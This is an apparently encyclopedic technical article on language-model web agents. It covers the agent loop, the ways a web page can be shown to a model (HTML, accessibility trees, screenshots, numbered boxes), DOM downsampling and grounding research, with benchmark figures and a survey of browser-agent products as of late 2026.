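# Language models as web agents: connecting model decisions to actions in the browser

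## What a web agent does at each step

A web agent is a language model, combined with supporting software, that carries out tasks by operating websites in a browser. Given an instruction such as "find me a cheap direct flight to Tokyo in March", it clicks, types and scrolls through web pages until it has found an answer or made the change the user wanted. Researchers class web agents as computer-use agents, a wider group that also includes agents that operate phones and desktop programs. Unlike a chatbot with a search tool, which only reads the web, a web agent can also fill in forms, change account settings and spend money, using the same pages that people use. The main technical difficulty is connecting the model to the browser, because the model produces text and the browser responds to clicks and keystrokes in particular places.

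### What a browser builds from a page

A website sends the browser HTML (HyperText Markup Language), which is text with tags that mark headings, links, buttons and form fields. The browser uses the HTML to build the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree with a node for every element. Scripts on the page can add, remove or alter nodes at any time, so the DOM a minute after loading may differ considerably from the original HTML. The browser then works out the size, position and style of each element and paints the result as pixels. The viewport is the visible rectangle of the page, and scrolling brings other parts into it.

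The browser also derives an accessibility tree from the DOM, a simpler tree for the screen readers that blind people use. It records each element's role, name and state and drops most of the styling. *MolmoWeb*, by Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, describes an openly published web agent from the Allen Institute for AI and shows such a tree for a Google search page. The search box is listed as a "combobox" with the name "Search", the state "focused" and the value "weather in Paris", followed by the suggestions and buttons.

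An iframe is an element that embeds a second page inside the first, with its own HTML and DOM. Sites often put card payment forms and maps in iframes, and software that reads only the outer page's DOM misses what is inside them.

### The loop

Between the model and the browser sits a layer of code, the harness. It collects an observation of the page and passes it to the model along with the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, the harness executes the action in the browser, and the resulting page supplies the next observation. Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026), in *WebChallenger*, write the standard form of this loop as

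*aₜ* = π(*oₜ*, *hₜ*)

The subscript *t* numbers the steps. The observation *oₜ* is what the harness shows the model of the page at that step, typically a screenshot or the full accessibility tree. The history *hₜ* is the record of earlier interactions. The policy π is the rule that turns the observation and history into a decision. In a standard web agent, applying this rule takes a single call to the language model. The action *aₜ* comes from the action space, the list of actions the agent may take.

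The formula omits the user's instruction, which the model needs at every step. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, Sager, Meyer and colleagues add it as *i* and write the simplest policy, one without any history, as *aₜ* ∼ π(· | *oₜ*, *i*). The sign ∼ means that the agent draws its action from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same task can differ as early as the first click. When Gupta and colleagues made their agent always take its most probable output, it sometimes kept scrolling or clicking the same spot after earlier attempts had failed. Using random sampling instead raised its success rate from 61.4% to 68.5% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites.

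Sager and colleagues also distinguish the observation from the state *sₜ*, which is the full condition of the computer environment at that moment. On a hotel site, the state includes the text below the viewport and the number of available rooms recorded in the hotel's database. The agent never sees the whole state, which is one reason the history matters. When a price scrolls out of view, the agent still has it only if the history includes it.

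MolmoWeb shows what the symbols stand for in a working system. At each step the model receives a screenshot of the viewport, the instruction, the page's title and address, and its own actions from the previous ten steps. It returns a "thought", which is a sentence or two of reasoning, and one of 13 actions. These include going to an address, clicking at a point, scrolling, typing, pressing a key, switching tabs, waiting and sending the user a message. The loop ends when the model ends it or reaches the step limit, which Gupta and colleagues set at 30 in some tests and 100 in others. The full record of a run is called its trajectory.

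### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user wants a refundable double room in Lisbon from 12 to 15 June 2027, for at most €150 a night, and the agent has just opened a booking site. The site is invented but has the usual parts of a booking site.

| Step | What the agent must perceive | What it must choose | What the browser executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cookie notice covers the search form | To clear the notice first | A click on "Reject all" |
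| 2 | The destination box is empty | To enter the city | A click in the box, then the keystrokes "Lisbon" |
| 3 | A list has opened that offers Lisbon in Portugal and Lisbon in Ohio | The Portuguese city | A click on that suggestion |
| 4 | The calendar shows December and January | To move forward to June | Several clicks on the "next month" arrow |
| 5 | June and July stand side by side, each with a 12 and a 15 | 12 June for arrival and 15 June for departure | A click on each date, then on "Search" |
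| 6 | Results have loaded, and the filters lie below the viewport | To keep only rooms with free cancellation | A scroll, then a click on a checkbox |
| 7 | One hotel lists the same room at €118 without refund and at €134 with free cancellation until 10 June | The €134 rate | A click that opens the terms of that rate |
| 8 | The terms confirm the dates, price and refund, and a "Reserve" button stands beneath them | To stop, because the user asked for a room and not yet for a booking | A message to the user with the hotel, price and deadline |

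How many steps this takes depends on the action space. MolmoWeb needs three actions for a simple search: clicking the search box, typing the query, and pressing Enter or clicking the search button. Gupta and colleagues note that a single action could combine all three. Hwang and colleagues treat filling in a whole form as one action. Their harness runs a fixed routine in which the model picks the fields to fill, supplies a value for each, and reviews the form before submitting it. Such an agent might cover steps 2 to 5 in one turn of its main loop, though that turn would include many smaller model calls.

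Several rows depend on elements that were not on the page one step earlier. The suggestions in step 3 appear only after the agent types a city. If the agent types "Lisbon" and goes straight to the calendar without selecting a suggestion, the destination may remain unset.

### Planning and grounding

Planning is choosing which action to take, and grounding is matching that action to the specific page element or screen point needed to perform it. Sager and colleagues give the example of converting "click submit button" into click(x,y), where x and y are the button's screen coordinates.

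The hotel task can fail through a wrong click or a wrong plan. In step 5, an agent may correctly plan to set 12 June as the arrival date but click the 12 in the July grid. In step 6, it may treat "Pay at the property" as meaning "refundable" and click that checkbox accurately, even though a hotel can take payment on arrival and still charge for a cancellation. The July mistake is easier to catch because the form now displays "12 July", and a model that rereads it can detect the mismatch. After the wrong filter is applied, the page looks consistent with the agent's plan, so the next observation gives no sign of the error.

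Test scores for the two skills are hard to compare. MolmoWeb-4B, the smaller of the two models that Gupta and colleagues trained, scored 87.2% on ScreenSpot, which tests only grounding, and completed 31.3% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, which consists of 300 tasks on 136 real websites. Either weak planning or small grounding errors that add up over many clicks could produce the lower score. If a task needs ten clicks, each with an 87.2% chance of hitting its target, and the agent never recovers from a miss, then all ten clicks succeed only about a quarter of the time.

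Some developers assign the work to separate components. To generate training data, Gupta and colleagues built a system in which a planner sets the next subgoal, an operator performs one browser action at a time, and a verifier checks the latest five screenshots to see whether the agent has reached the subgoal. This system completed 78.5% of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 74.4% for the operator's model alone. Because the system added the verifier and two other models along with the planner, the gain does not show that separate planning helps by itself. Gupta and colleagues also report that MolmoWeb's written thought sometimes correctly calls for typing some text and pressing Enter, but the action it returns only presses Enter. This is not clearly a planning error or an error in locating where to click, since the plan was right and the typing step was lost before the model had to locate anything.

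### Why a page is harder to use than a function

Programs normally use one another through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of functions with documented inputs and outputs. If the booking site offered a function such as search_rooms(city, arrival, departure, refundable), the model could fill in four values, and one call would replace most of the steps in the table above. Gupta and colleagues accept that this works well where such functions exist and the developer knows them in advance. They argue for the browser because it is more general, as much useful work is done through pages with no suitable API. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as examples.

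The drawback of that generality is that a page can change between the observation and the click, whereas a function keeps its name and inputs until someone revises it. A room may sell out, or a late-loading banner may push the button down. Sager and colleagues found that research systems are commonly designed as if the screen stays still between actions. These systems take a screenshot only after each action, so they don't observe events that occur in between.

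Sites that look alike may also have different code. One calendar may be a proper table with labelled dates, while another is a set of generic boxes. Sager and colleagues suspect that agents trained on such code become brittle, because the helpful labels are optional and real sites often omit them or use them inconsistently. Page text is another hazard, because strangers write much of it and some may plant instructions for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

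The agent cannot undo some of its actions. MolmoWeb's action space includes go_back, which returns the browser to the previous page but does not cancel a reservation or unsend a message. In step 8 of the example, with card details already stored on the site, one click on "Reserve" could commit the user to three nights in Lisbon.

### From World of Bits to the products of late 2026

Work on agents for ordinary web interfaces took shape in 2017 with World of Bits, a platform from Tianlin Shi and colleagues on which programs acted through mouse and keyboard. Its best-known part was MiniWoB, a set of tiny artificial pages, each with one short task such as clicking a named button or picking a date. An extended version, MiniWoB++, followed in 2018. Many agents of that period learned by trial and error with a reward for success, a method called reinforcement learning. The pages had unrealistically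 uniform HTML, which gave an advantage to agents that read the code. Sager and colleagues cite a 2022 agent that used both text and images; its performance fell by 75% without the text.

Large language models changed web agents, and researchers moved the tests closer to real websites. Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset, holds about 2,400 recorded tasks from 137 real websites, with an average of 7.3 steps each. Sager and colleagues report that on realistic sites like these, agents that read only text succeeded less than 10% of the time, while agents built on models that also accept images reached up to 38%. WebArena came soon afterwards, with 812 tasks in six simulated environments. Its pages respond to the agent's actions, so a wrong click has consequences that don't appear in a recording. By 2024, screenshots had become the most common observation among the 87 agents in the survey, and companies had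 begun to show commercial prototypes.

By December 2026 the general public could buy several web agents, which differ in whose browser they operate and which of the user's accounts they can reach. Claude in Chrome, an extension from the AI company Anthropic, works inside the user's own browser with the user's existing logins. It reads pages, types, clicks links, moves between pages and fills in forms. Anthropic's *claude for chrome* announced an initial pilot for 1,000 subscribers, and Anthropic now offers the extension on every paid plan. Google has built a comparable feature, auto browse, into Chrome. *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google first limited it to its two more expensive AI plans, then extended it in December to the cheaper one in the United States and India. The search company Perplexity has its own browser, Comet,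 and in September began requiring paid "Computer credits" for Comet's browser control. *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that this angered subscribers who were already paying.

Other products give the agent its own browser. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes one in the company's desktop app that is separate from the user's tabs and logins. OpenAI started with a complete browser, ChatGPT Atlas, launched in October 2025. Nine months later it announced that it would close Atlas, with a target date of 9 August 2026. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reports that Atlas's functions moved into the ChatGPT desktop app, which gained a built-in browser that can log into accounts and download files, and a second browser on OpenAI's servers where agents work remotely. MediaPost's *OpenAI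 Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) adds that some features moved to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome.

In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, assistants that keep working on standing assignments after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as watching several websites for a suitable apartment and noticing a $300 price drop on a recently bought television. At first, users with personal accounts needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to the cheaper Plus plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager.

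The companies also differ in when they require human approval. In the United States, Plus and Pro subscribers approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. Claude in Chrome used to require approval for every action. By default, it now acts without approval when a second model, a safety classifier, classifies the action as safe and consistent with the user's request. Users can switch back to approving every action.

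## Choosing how to show the page to the model

A harness can show the model a page as HTML, as an accessibility tree, as a screenshot, or as a screenshot with numbered boxes drawn over the controls (Set-of-Mark). The choice can greatly affect results. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% of 330 office tasks from accessibility trees and 73.3% of the same tasks from HTML. Several weaker models did worse with HTML.

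### How each view is made

Developers measure the size of an observation in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, which average about four characters each. More tokens cost more and take longer to process.

**HTML.** The harness writes out the browser's current DOM as text, usually after removing scripts, styles and empty elements. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrowserGym, a browser environment that also labels each element with an identifier, its coordinates, and whether it is visible and clickable. HTML keeps the nesting of elements, link addresses, and attributes such as class names, which users don't see. It does not show what the page looks like, and it is by far the longest view, averaging 56,653 tokens per step in the GPT-5.1 test.

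**Accessibility tree.** The harness only has to fetch the accessibility tree from the browser and print it. BrowserGym, as described in *Region4Web* (2026), drops nodes with no accessible content and prints each remaining node on an indented line with its identifier, role, name and value. The trees in the GPT-5.1 test averaged 6,720 tokens. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single weight field took more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree.

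The tree is shorter than the HTML because it omits information. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows an early Wikipedia page in both formats, and the tree lists one link as "link 'Home', clickable, visible", without the address given in the HTML. BrowserGym also deletes wrapper elements that have no properties of their own. On a shop page, this can turn separate product cards into one flat list of titles, prices and "Add" buttons. *Region4Web* keeps a wrapper if at least two of its branches contain something visible.

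**Screenshot.** The harness captures the viewport as an image. The image shows layout, colour, pictures and which elements cover others, but not link addresses, the contents of closed menus or anything further down the page. *Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) reports an average size of 2,294 tokens. The model usually has to answer with coordinates.

**Numbered boxes.** The harness finds the interactive elements in the DOM, draws a numbered box around each visible one, and then takes the screenshot. It usually sends a text list as well. In Schiepanski and Piël's version, the list gives each element's number, tag and text, and the whole observation averages 3,754 tokens. The model can choose an element by its number instead of giving its position. Because the harness finds the controls through the DOM, it can miss controls that the DOM doesn't show. Drawing the boxes on the live page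 can also make it flicker.

### One form in all four views

Suppose the hotel site has a small form with an arrival date, a dropdown for guests, and a search button that shows only a magnifying glass. Its HTML might look like this:

```
<label for="arr">Arrival</label>
<input id="arr" type="date" value="2027-06-12">
<label for="gst">Guests</label>
<select id="gst">
  <option>1 adult</option>
  <option selected>2 adults</option>
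  <option>3 adults</option>
</select>
<button class="btn icon-search"><svg>...</svg></button>
```

The accessibility tree, slightly simplified, is shorter:

```
[21] date 'Arrival', value='2027-06-12'
[22] combobox 'Guests', value='2 adults'
    [23] option '1 adult'
    [24] option '2 adults', selected
    [25] option '3 adults'
[26] button ''
```

The screenshot shows "12/06/2027" under "Arrival", "2 adults" under "Guests", and the magnifying glass. The Set-of-Mark version draws boxes 1, 2 and 3 on that picture and adds this list:

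```
[1] input
[2] select: 1 adult 2 adults 3 adults
[3] button
```

| Control | HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot | Numbered boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date field | Clear | Clear | Ambiguous: 12 June or 6 December | Ambiguous, because the list omits the value |
| Dropdown | All options and the current choice | All options and the current choice | Current choice only | Current choice in the picture, all options in the list |
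| Icon button | Class name hints at its purpose | Purpose missing | Clear from the icon | Clear from the icon |

If the form had a second icon button to clear it, the tree would contain two nameless buttons and the model would have to guess between them. The class name "icon-search" helps a model that reads HTML, but many sites generate class names automatically, and a name like "x7f2" wouldn't help.

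This form is also easier than many real ones because it uses the browser's built-in dropdown. Some sites build their own dropdowns and add the options to the DOM only after a click, so none of the four views lists them beforehand. In HTML, a form field's "value" attribute normally holds the value the page started with, so a harness must copy in whatever the agent has typed since.

### Shortening long pages

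The 330 office tasks come from WorkArena and include filtering lists, filling in forms and ordering equipment. They run on ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use for internal requests and records. Even after removing scripts, styles and empty elements, Drouin and colleagues found that the pages' HTML ran from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens. Enomoto and colleagues allowed 15 steps per task. At their average page lengths, a model that used every step would read about 850,000 tokens of HTML, compared with about 100,000 tokens of accessibility tree.

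Cutting the text off at a fixed length is the simplest remedy, but it may remove the button the agent needs. Schiepanski and Piël instead propose DOM downsampling. The idea comes from signal processing, where one value can stand for a group of neighbouring values, roughly as a compressed photograph stores one colour for a patch of pixels.

Their program, D2Snap, relies on ratings that they collected from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o sorted HTML tags into containers, content, interactive elements and others. It also scored each tag and attribute from 0 to 1 for how much it helps a user understand the interface. The program then works through the DOM from the innermost nodes outwards and treats each kind of node differently:

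- It merges nested containers and keeps the tag with the higher score. The setting *k* controls how many levels disappear. With *k* = 0.5, a tree four levels high shrinks to two.
- It rewrites content elements, such as headings and tables, in Markdown, a notation with far fewer symbols than HTML.
- It keeps interactive elements, such as buttons and links.
- It deletes elements of any other kind, including scripts and styles.
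- It splits text into sentences, ranks them by relevance, and deletes the lowest-ranking share, *l*.
- It deletes attributes that score below a threshold, *m*.

The threshold can remove information the agent needs. GPT-4o gave "class" a score of 0.7 and "value" only 0.5, so on the hotel form, *m* = 0.6 would keep the hint about the search button and delete the date.

To test the program, Schiepanski and Piël drew 18 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, six at each of three difficulty levels. They saved every notably different page while a person solved each task, which gave 52 snapshots. Two people with web development experience then marked the sets of elements that would advance the task on each page. GPT-4o received the task and one snapshot and had to name the elements to use. It succeeded if its answer contained every element in one of the marked sets.

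| Observation | Success rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain screenshot | 0% | 2,294 |
| Numbered boxes, picture and list | 65% | 3,754 |
| Numbered boxes, list only | 63% | 1,461 |
| Raw DOM, cut off at 8,192 tokens | 38% | 8,121 |
| D2Snap, all nesting removed | 67% | 7,178 |
| D2Snap, *k* = 0.6, *l* = 0.9, *m* = 0.3 | 73% | 18,943 |

Downsampling clearly beat cutting off the text. The smaller differences are less certain because each snapshot changes a score by about two percentage points. The 67% and 65% scores differ by one snapshot, and the best D2Snap setting beat the numbered boxes by about four snapshots. The scoring also did not penalise GPT-4o for naming extra elements, although a single wrong click can make a real run fail. Plain screenshots scored 0% because GPT-4o was poor at giving coordinates, so we can infer little from that score about models trained to do this.

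Other methods try to keep only the parts of the page relevant to the task. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues compared several of these in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026). They started from successful runs and removed page elements until the agent failed, to find which ones it needed. In most cases it needed a single element. Removing all the text would have deleted something essential in 59.5% of cases on WebLinx, a set of recorded steps from real websites, but in 30.5% on WorkArena, where attributes mattered more. The most important attribute there was "value", which GPT-4o had scored fairly low for D2Snap.

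Choosing the relevant parts can also take longer than reading the whole page. FocusAgent, which has a language model pick out the useful elements, took 106 seconds per WorkArena page, while a complete step with the full HTML took 66 seconds. Ranking elements by their similarity to the task is much faster but can miss a button whose text shares no words with the instruction. The best compromise was a small pruning program that an automated search tuned for each benchmark. On WorkArena, it cut the time per step to 30 seconds, but the agent's success rate fell to 84% of its original value.

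### The case for screenshots alone

Gupta and colleagues gave MolmoWeb no page text beyond the title and address, and give three reasons. An agent that sees what people see is easier for people to follow. DOM-based text differs between sites, can change after a minor update, and may be incomplete or misleading when scripts generate the content. This text can also take tens of thousands of tokens, while a screenshot shows the same content compactly.

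The argument about token use is right for very large pages but overstates the typical gap. Trees averaged 6,720 tokens on WorkArena, about three times Schiepanski and Piël's figure for a screenshot. The argument about inconsistent code is stronger, especially for agents that also work outside the browser. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers desktop, mobile and web tasks, uses screenshots alone for its main results because many applications do not provide clean structured data.

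MolmoWeb's scores show that a small model can work well this way. The 8-billion-parameter version completed 78.2% of WebVoyager tasks, while an agent that gave GPT-4o numbered boxes completed 65.1%. However, an agent that used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and read only accessibility trees scored higher, at 85.6%. It also completed 55.3% of the shopping tasks in DeepShop, compared with MolmoWeb's 42.3%. This agent had produced much of MolmoWeb's training data. Gupta and colleagues point out that Gemini is presumably much larger and could pick elements by number, whereas MolmoWeb had to find the right pixel and read text from an image. MolmoWeb sometimes misread small text.

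Their results also include GPT-5 with two views of the page. It scored 70.6% on WebVoyager with trees and 90.6% with pictures marked with numbered boxes, but the tree agent had 30 steps per task and the other had 100. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 improved the Gemini tree agent's score by 11 points, so the extra steps may account for much of the difference between the GPT-5 scores.

### The case for structured text

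Structured text gives the model exact words and values, and it lets the model name an element instead of estimating its position. The *Read More, Think More* experiments are the best evidence on which kind of text to use, because Enomoto and colleagues changed how the page was shown while keeping the model and tasks the same.

| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% |
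| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% |

The stronger models did better with HTML, and GPT-5.1 gained twice as much from it when it reasoned for longer. Most of the weaker models did worse with it. The smaller gpt-oss model, for example, more often tried to use elements that did not exist. The trees used indentation and the HTML used tags, so Enomoto and colleagues also tested some models with both views in the same format and found the same pattern.

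The effect of HTML varied by task. Nearly all of Claude's improvement came from filtering lists, where it completed about 39 more of the 60 tasks. GPT-5.1 improved at filtering, sorting and reading charts but got slightly worse at filling in forms. One possible reason for the gains is that this HTML included styling information, such as the z-index, a number that helps determine which element lies on top. When the agents had HTML, another element blocked their clicks less often. Enomoto and colleagues did not remove the styling to test this explanation. All their tasks ran on ServiceNow, so the size of the gain may differ elsewhere.

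For smaller models, a better-organised accessibility tree may be more useful than a longer one. Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (*Compressed-a11y*, 2026) ran an open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that includes Chrome. They removed invisible and duplicate elements, sorted the rest by screen position, and grouped neighbours. In Chrome, this reduced the average tree from about 5,500 tokens to 1,700. It also raised success rates in most of the applications they tested, but not in tasks that spanned several applications. The same model did worse overall with screenshots alone.

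Hwang and colleagues' harness splits the DOM into sections and has a model write a one-sentence summary of each, like a table of contents. The agent reads the summaries and opens only the sections it needs. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it completed 70.9% of WorkArena tasks, close to GPT-5.1's score with full HTML. The system also explores each site beforehand and has fixed routines for forms and menus, so the page format explains only part of the result.

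### Adding a second view

Combining text with a picture seems an obvious solution, since the model can identify the magnifying glass from the picture and read the date from the text. The model also needs to be able to match items in the text with items in the picture. For visual tasks, *LOWAGENT*, a benchmark by Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026), provides a numbered list of links and forms and a screenshot marked with the same numbers. Some of these tasks ask the agent to find a product from a photograph, which it could not do from text alone.

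A picture adds less when the text already contains what the agent needs. Enomoto and colleagues added screenshots to accessibility trees for eight model configurations, with results ranging from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 6.7. The screenshots added roughly 700 tokens per step. In Schiepanski and Piël's test, success fell from 65% to 63%, a difference of one snapshot, when the picture was removed from the numbered boxes and only the list remained.

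*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports a similar check on a calendar site. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 ordinary tasks with the tree and 9 of 105 with the tree and a screenshot. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the low scores make a benefit hard to detect. Still, none of these tests supports sending both views at every step.

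### What each view can miss

A **canvas** is an area that a script paints directly, often for maps, charts or drawing tools. The DOM contains the canvas element but not the shapes inside it, so text views may show nothing useful. D2Snap deletes the element. A Set-of-Mark harness cannot draw a box around a button painted on a canvas, although the button still appears in the picture.

**Iframes and shadow DOM** can hide content from harnesses that read a page with a script. Browsers stop a script on one site from reading an iframe from another. A shadow DOM is a separate tree attached to an element, and a simple copy of the page's HTML leaves it out. BrowserGym can handle both because it controls the browser from outside the page. Screenshots show whatever the browser has drawn, including content from iframes and shadow DOM.

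**Hidden and covered elements** create the opposite problem, because a text version of the page may include controls the agent cannot use yet. Some WorkArena forms, for example, keep fields behind tabs. A pop-up can also cover a button that still appears in the accessibility tree, and Takeshita and colleagues warn that the tree does not show which element is in front. Their program looks for pop-ups by checking whether a cluster of new elements has appeared since the previous tree. A screenshot shows the covering element directly.

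An ordinary screenshot doesn't show content below the viewport until the agent scrolls. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an agent reading the DOM or accessibility tree may be able to choose a button there without scrolling first, if the harness includes off-screen elements.

**Missing labels** are common, and they affect the accessibility tree most. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, runs automated checks on the home pages of the top million websites each year. In the 2026 survey, 51% of the pages had a form field without a proper label, 46.3% had an empty link and 30.6% had an empty button, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*. WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* reports that the average number of detected errors per page rose from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026.

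These percentages count pages with at least one fault. The share of individual form fields that were not properly labelled was lower, at 34.2% (WebAIM, 2025). WebAIM also found 40% more errors than average on shopping pages, which is a problem for shopping agents. These faults probably affect agents somewhat less than the figures suggest, because a browser can sometimes use a field's placeholder text as its name in the tree. An icon button with no text often has no such fallback. *Region4Web* uses the address of a nameless link or image as its name, which helps when the address contains a word such as "checkout".

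### Which view to use

The harness should send screenshots to a model trained to act on them, such as MolmoWeb. For a general-purpose model that can choose elements by number, the accessibility tree is the better starting point because it is compact and also works with weaker models.

Full HTML is worth trying with a strong model that has time to reason, particularly for filtering and sorting long lists, but the developer must pay for roughly eight times as much input as the tree requires. If the HTML is too long for the model or the budget, downsampling it is safer than cutting it off.

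The harness should add a screenshot with matching numbers when the text is probably incomplete. Warning signs include a button with no name, a canvas, an empty iframe or a click that another element has blocked. Software can detect all of these, so the harness doesn't need to send a screenshot at every step. Tasks that depend on photographs, colours or layout need a screenshot from the start.

Developers should then compare the likely options on their own tasks, using the same model and step limit. The strongest evidence for HTML comes from one company's software and from models older than the GPT-6 generation, so the size of the gain and how strong a model must be to benefit may differ with other software or newer models.

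## Matching an intended action to an element or a point

Once a model has decided to press the magnifying glass on the hotel form, the harness needs a target, either an element in the DOM or a pair of screen coordinates. How the model can specify that target depends on how the harness presents the page. The model can return a number if it receives a numbered list of elements, but it has to return coordinates if it receives a plain screenshot.

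### Four ways to pick the target

The simplest procedure is to have the model choose from a numbered list. The harness numbers the page's controls, the model replies with something like click(26), and the harness looks up element 26. The model does not estimate a position, so it cannot miss a control by a few pixels. It can still choose the wrong number, and it cannot reach a control that the list omits.

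Long pages make such lists unwieldy, so some agents rank the elements first. A small model or program scores every element against the current step, and the main model chooses from the best few. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune4Web*, have a language model read a short instruction, such as "find the destination field", and supply keywords with weights. A fixed program then scores each element:

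score = Σ *w* × *α* × *β*

The sum runs over every match between a keyword, with weight *w*, and one of the element's attributes. The factor *α* is highest for an exact match and lowest for a fuzzy one, and *β* is highest for visible text and lowest for attributes such as class names. The 20 highest-scoring elements go on to the next stage. On the hotel form, the keyword "search" could match the nameless button only through its class name, "icon-search", which has the lowest *β*.

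Zhang and colleagues tested this with correct instructions for each step, so the model only had to find the element. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters chose correctly 46.8% of the time from unpruned HTML and 88.3% from the shortlist. The shortlist contained the right element in 97.5% of cases. When the researchers ensured that it always did, accuracy rose only to 90.3%, so most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong element from the shortlist.

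A third procedure divides the work between two models. The first, the planner, writes a description of the target, such as "the magnifying-glass button below the guests field". The second, the locator, finds the target in the screenshot and returns its coordinates. Developers can replace the planner without retraining the locator, but the locator has no information about the intended action beyond the description.

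Finally, a single model can take the screenshot as input and output the coordinates directly, as MolmoWeb does. This requires no list or intermediate description, but the coordinates must fall within the control.

### SeeAct and the cost of poor grounding

An early study measured how much an agent loses at this stage. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, built an agent called SeeAct around GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. At each step, GPT-4V saw the screenshot, the task and the previous actions, and described the next action in words. SeeAct then had to convert the description into a triple (*e*, *o*, *v*): the element, the operation, and any value to type or select. Simple text parsing recovered the operation and value reasonably well. For the element, Zheng and colleagues tried three methods:

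- With element attributes, GPT-4V also stated the target's text and type, such as "Find Your Truck" and "button". A program searched the DOM for a match, and GPT-4V chose if there were several.
- With textual choices, a small ranking model kept 50 elements, and GPT-4V picked one from multiple-choice lists of their HTML.
- With image annotation, the harness drew labelled boxes around the ranked elements, a form of Set-of-Mark, and GPT-4V named a label.

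For comparison, people identified the intended elements from GPT-4V's descriptions. Zheng and colleagues call this oracle grounding. They ran all four versions on 30 recorded tasks from each of three Mind2Web test sets. A step succeeded if both the element and the operation matched the recording.

| Grounding method | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element attributes | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
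| Image annotation | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Textual choices | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| People | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

The best automatic method scored 20 to 32 points lower than the people did. Better software could probably close only part of that gap, because a person can also make sense of a vague description.

Searching by attributes often failed because a control had no text or the relevant text belonged to a neighbouring element. To find out why image annotation did badly, Zheng and colleagues examined 100 steps where GPT-4V described the right action but chose the wrong target. In 54, the target had no box or label and GPT-4V made one up. In the other 46, it found the right box but gave the wrong label.

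SeeAct also attempted 90 tasks on live websites, while a person watched for harmful actions and judged success. It completed 37.8% of the tasks with textual choices and 51.1% with human grounding, a difference of 12 tasks. The gap was wider on longer tasks, where one wrong click can spoil the steps after it. Even with people finding every target, the agent failed about half the tasks, so many of its failures had causes other than grounding.

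Two methods that did badly in this study later became common. One was numbered boxes, which the GPT-4o agent in the previous section used on WebVoyager. The other was predicting coordinates. Zheng and colleagues tested CogAgent, a model trained to return screen positions, and it found the recorded element in only 18% to 22% of steps. Coordinate prediction became more accurate with better training data.

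### Training models to return a point

Web pages are a convenient source of grounding examples because the browser provides both an element's name and its position. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SeeClick*, collected about 300,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. From these pages they took elements with visible text and elements with a "title" attribute, which holds the text that appears when the pointer hovers over an icon. They added data from mobile apps and general conversations about images, for a total of a million training examples. A typical example pairs an instruction with the point to click, such as "click (0.49, 0.40)", given as fractions of the screen's width and height.

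Cheng and colleagues also created ScreenSpot, a test with over 600 screenshots of phones, desktop programs and websites, and about 1,200 instructions. People drew a box around each target, and a predicted point counts as correct if it falls inside the box. SeeClick scored 53.4%, compared with 16.2% for GPT-4V and 5.2% for Qwen-VL, the open model on which SeeClick is based. On websites, SeeClick found 55.7% of text targets but only 32.5% of icons and other controls without text.

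The extra grounding training also helped with whole tasks. After further training on the same 2,800 demonstrations, SeeClick completed 67.0% of attempts on 35 kinds of MiniWoB task and Qwen-VL completed 48.4%.

SeeClick's web examples mostly named a control by its text. Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, wanted a locator that could handle the many other ways people and planners refer to controls. A heart-shaped button might be "the hollow heart", "the button below the Pokémon shirt" or "favourite the Pokémon shirt". They used rules and language models to write such descriptions from the HTML and the picture. Their dataset covers 10 million elements in 1.3 million screenshots, and over 90% of the elements come from web pages. The correct answer for each element is its centre point in pixels.

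The resulting locator, UGround, scored 73.3% on ScreenSpot and found 70.4% of the web icons and widgets. When GPT-4o expanded the test's short instructions into fuller descriptions, UGround's score rose to 81.4%. SeeClick's score fell to 52.3% with the same kind of descriptions, which suggests that UGround's varied training examples mattered. The underlying model mattered too, since a newer model of the same size that Gou and colleagues trained on the same data scored 86.3% without GPT-4o's descriptions.

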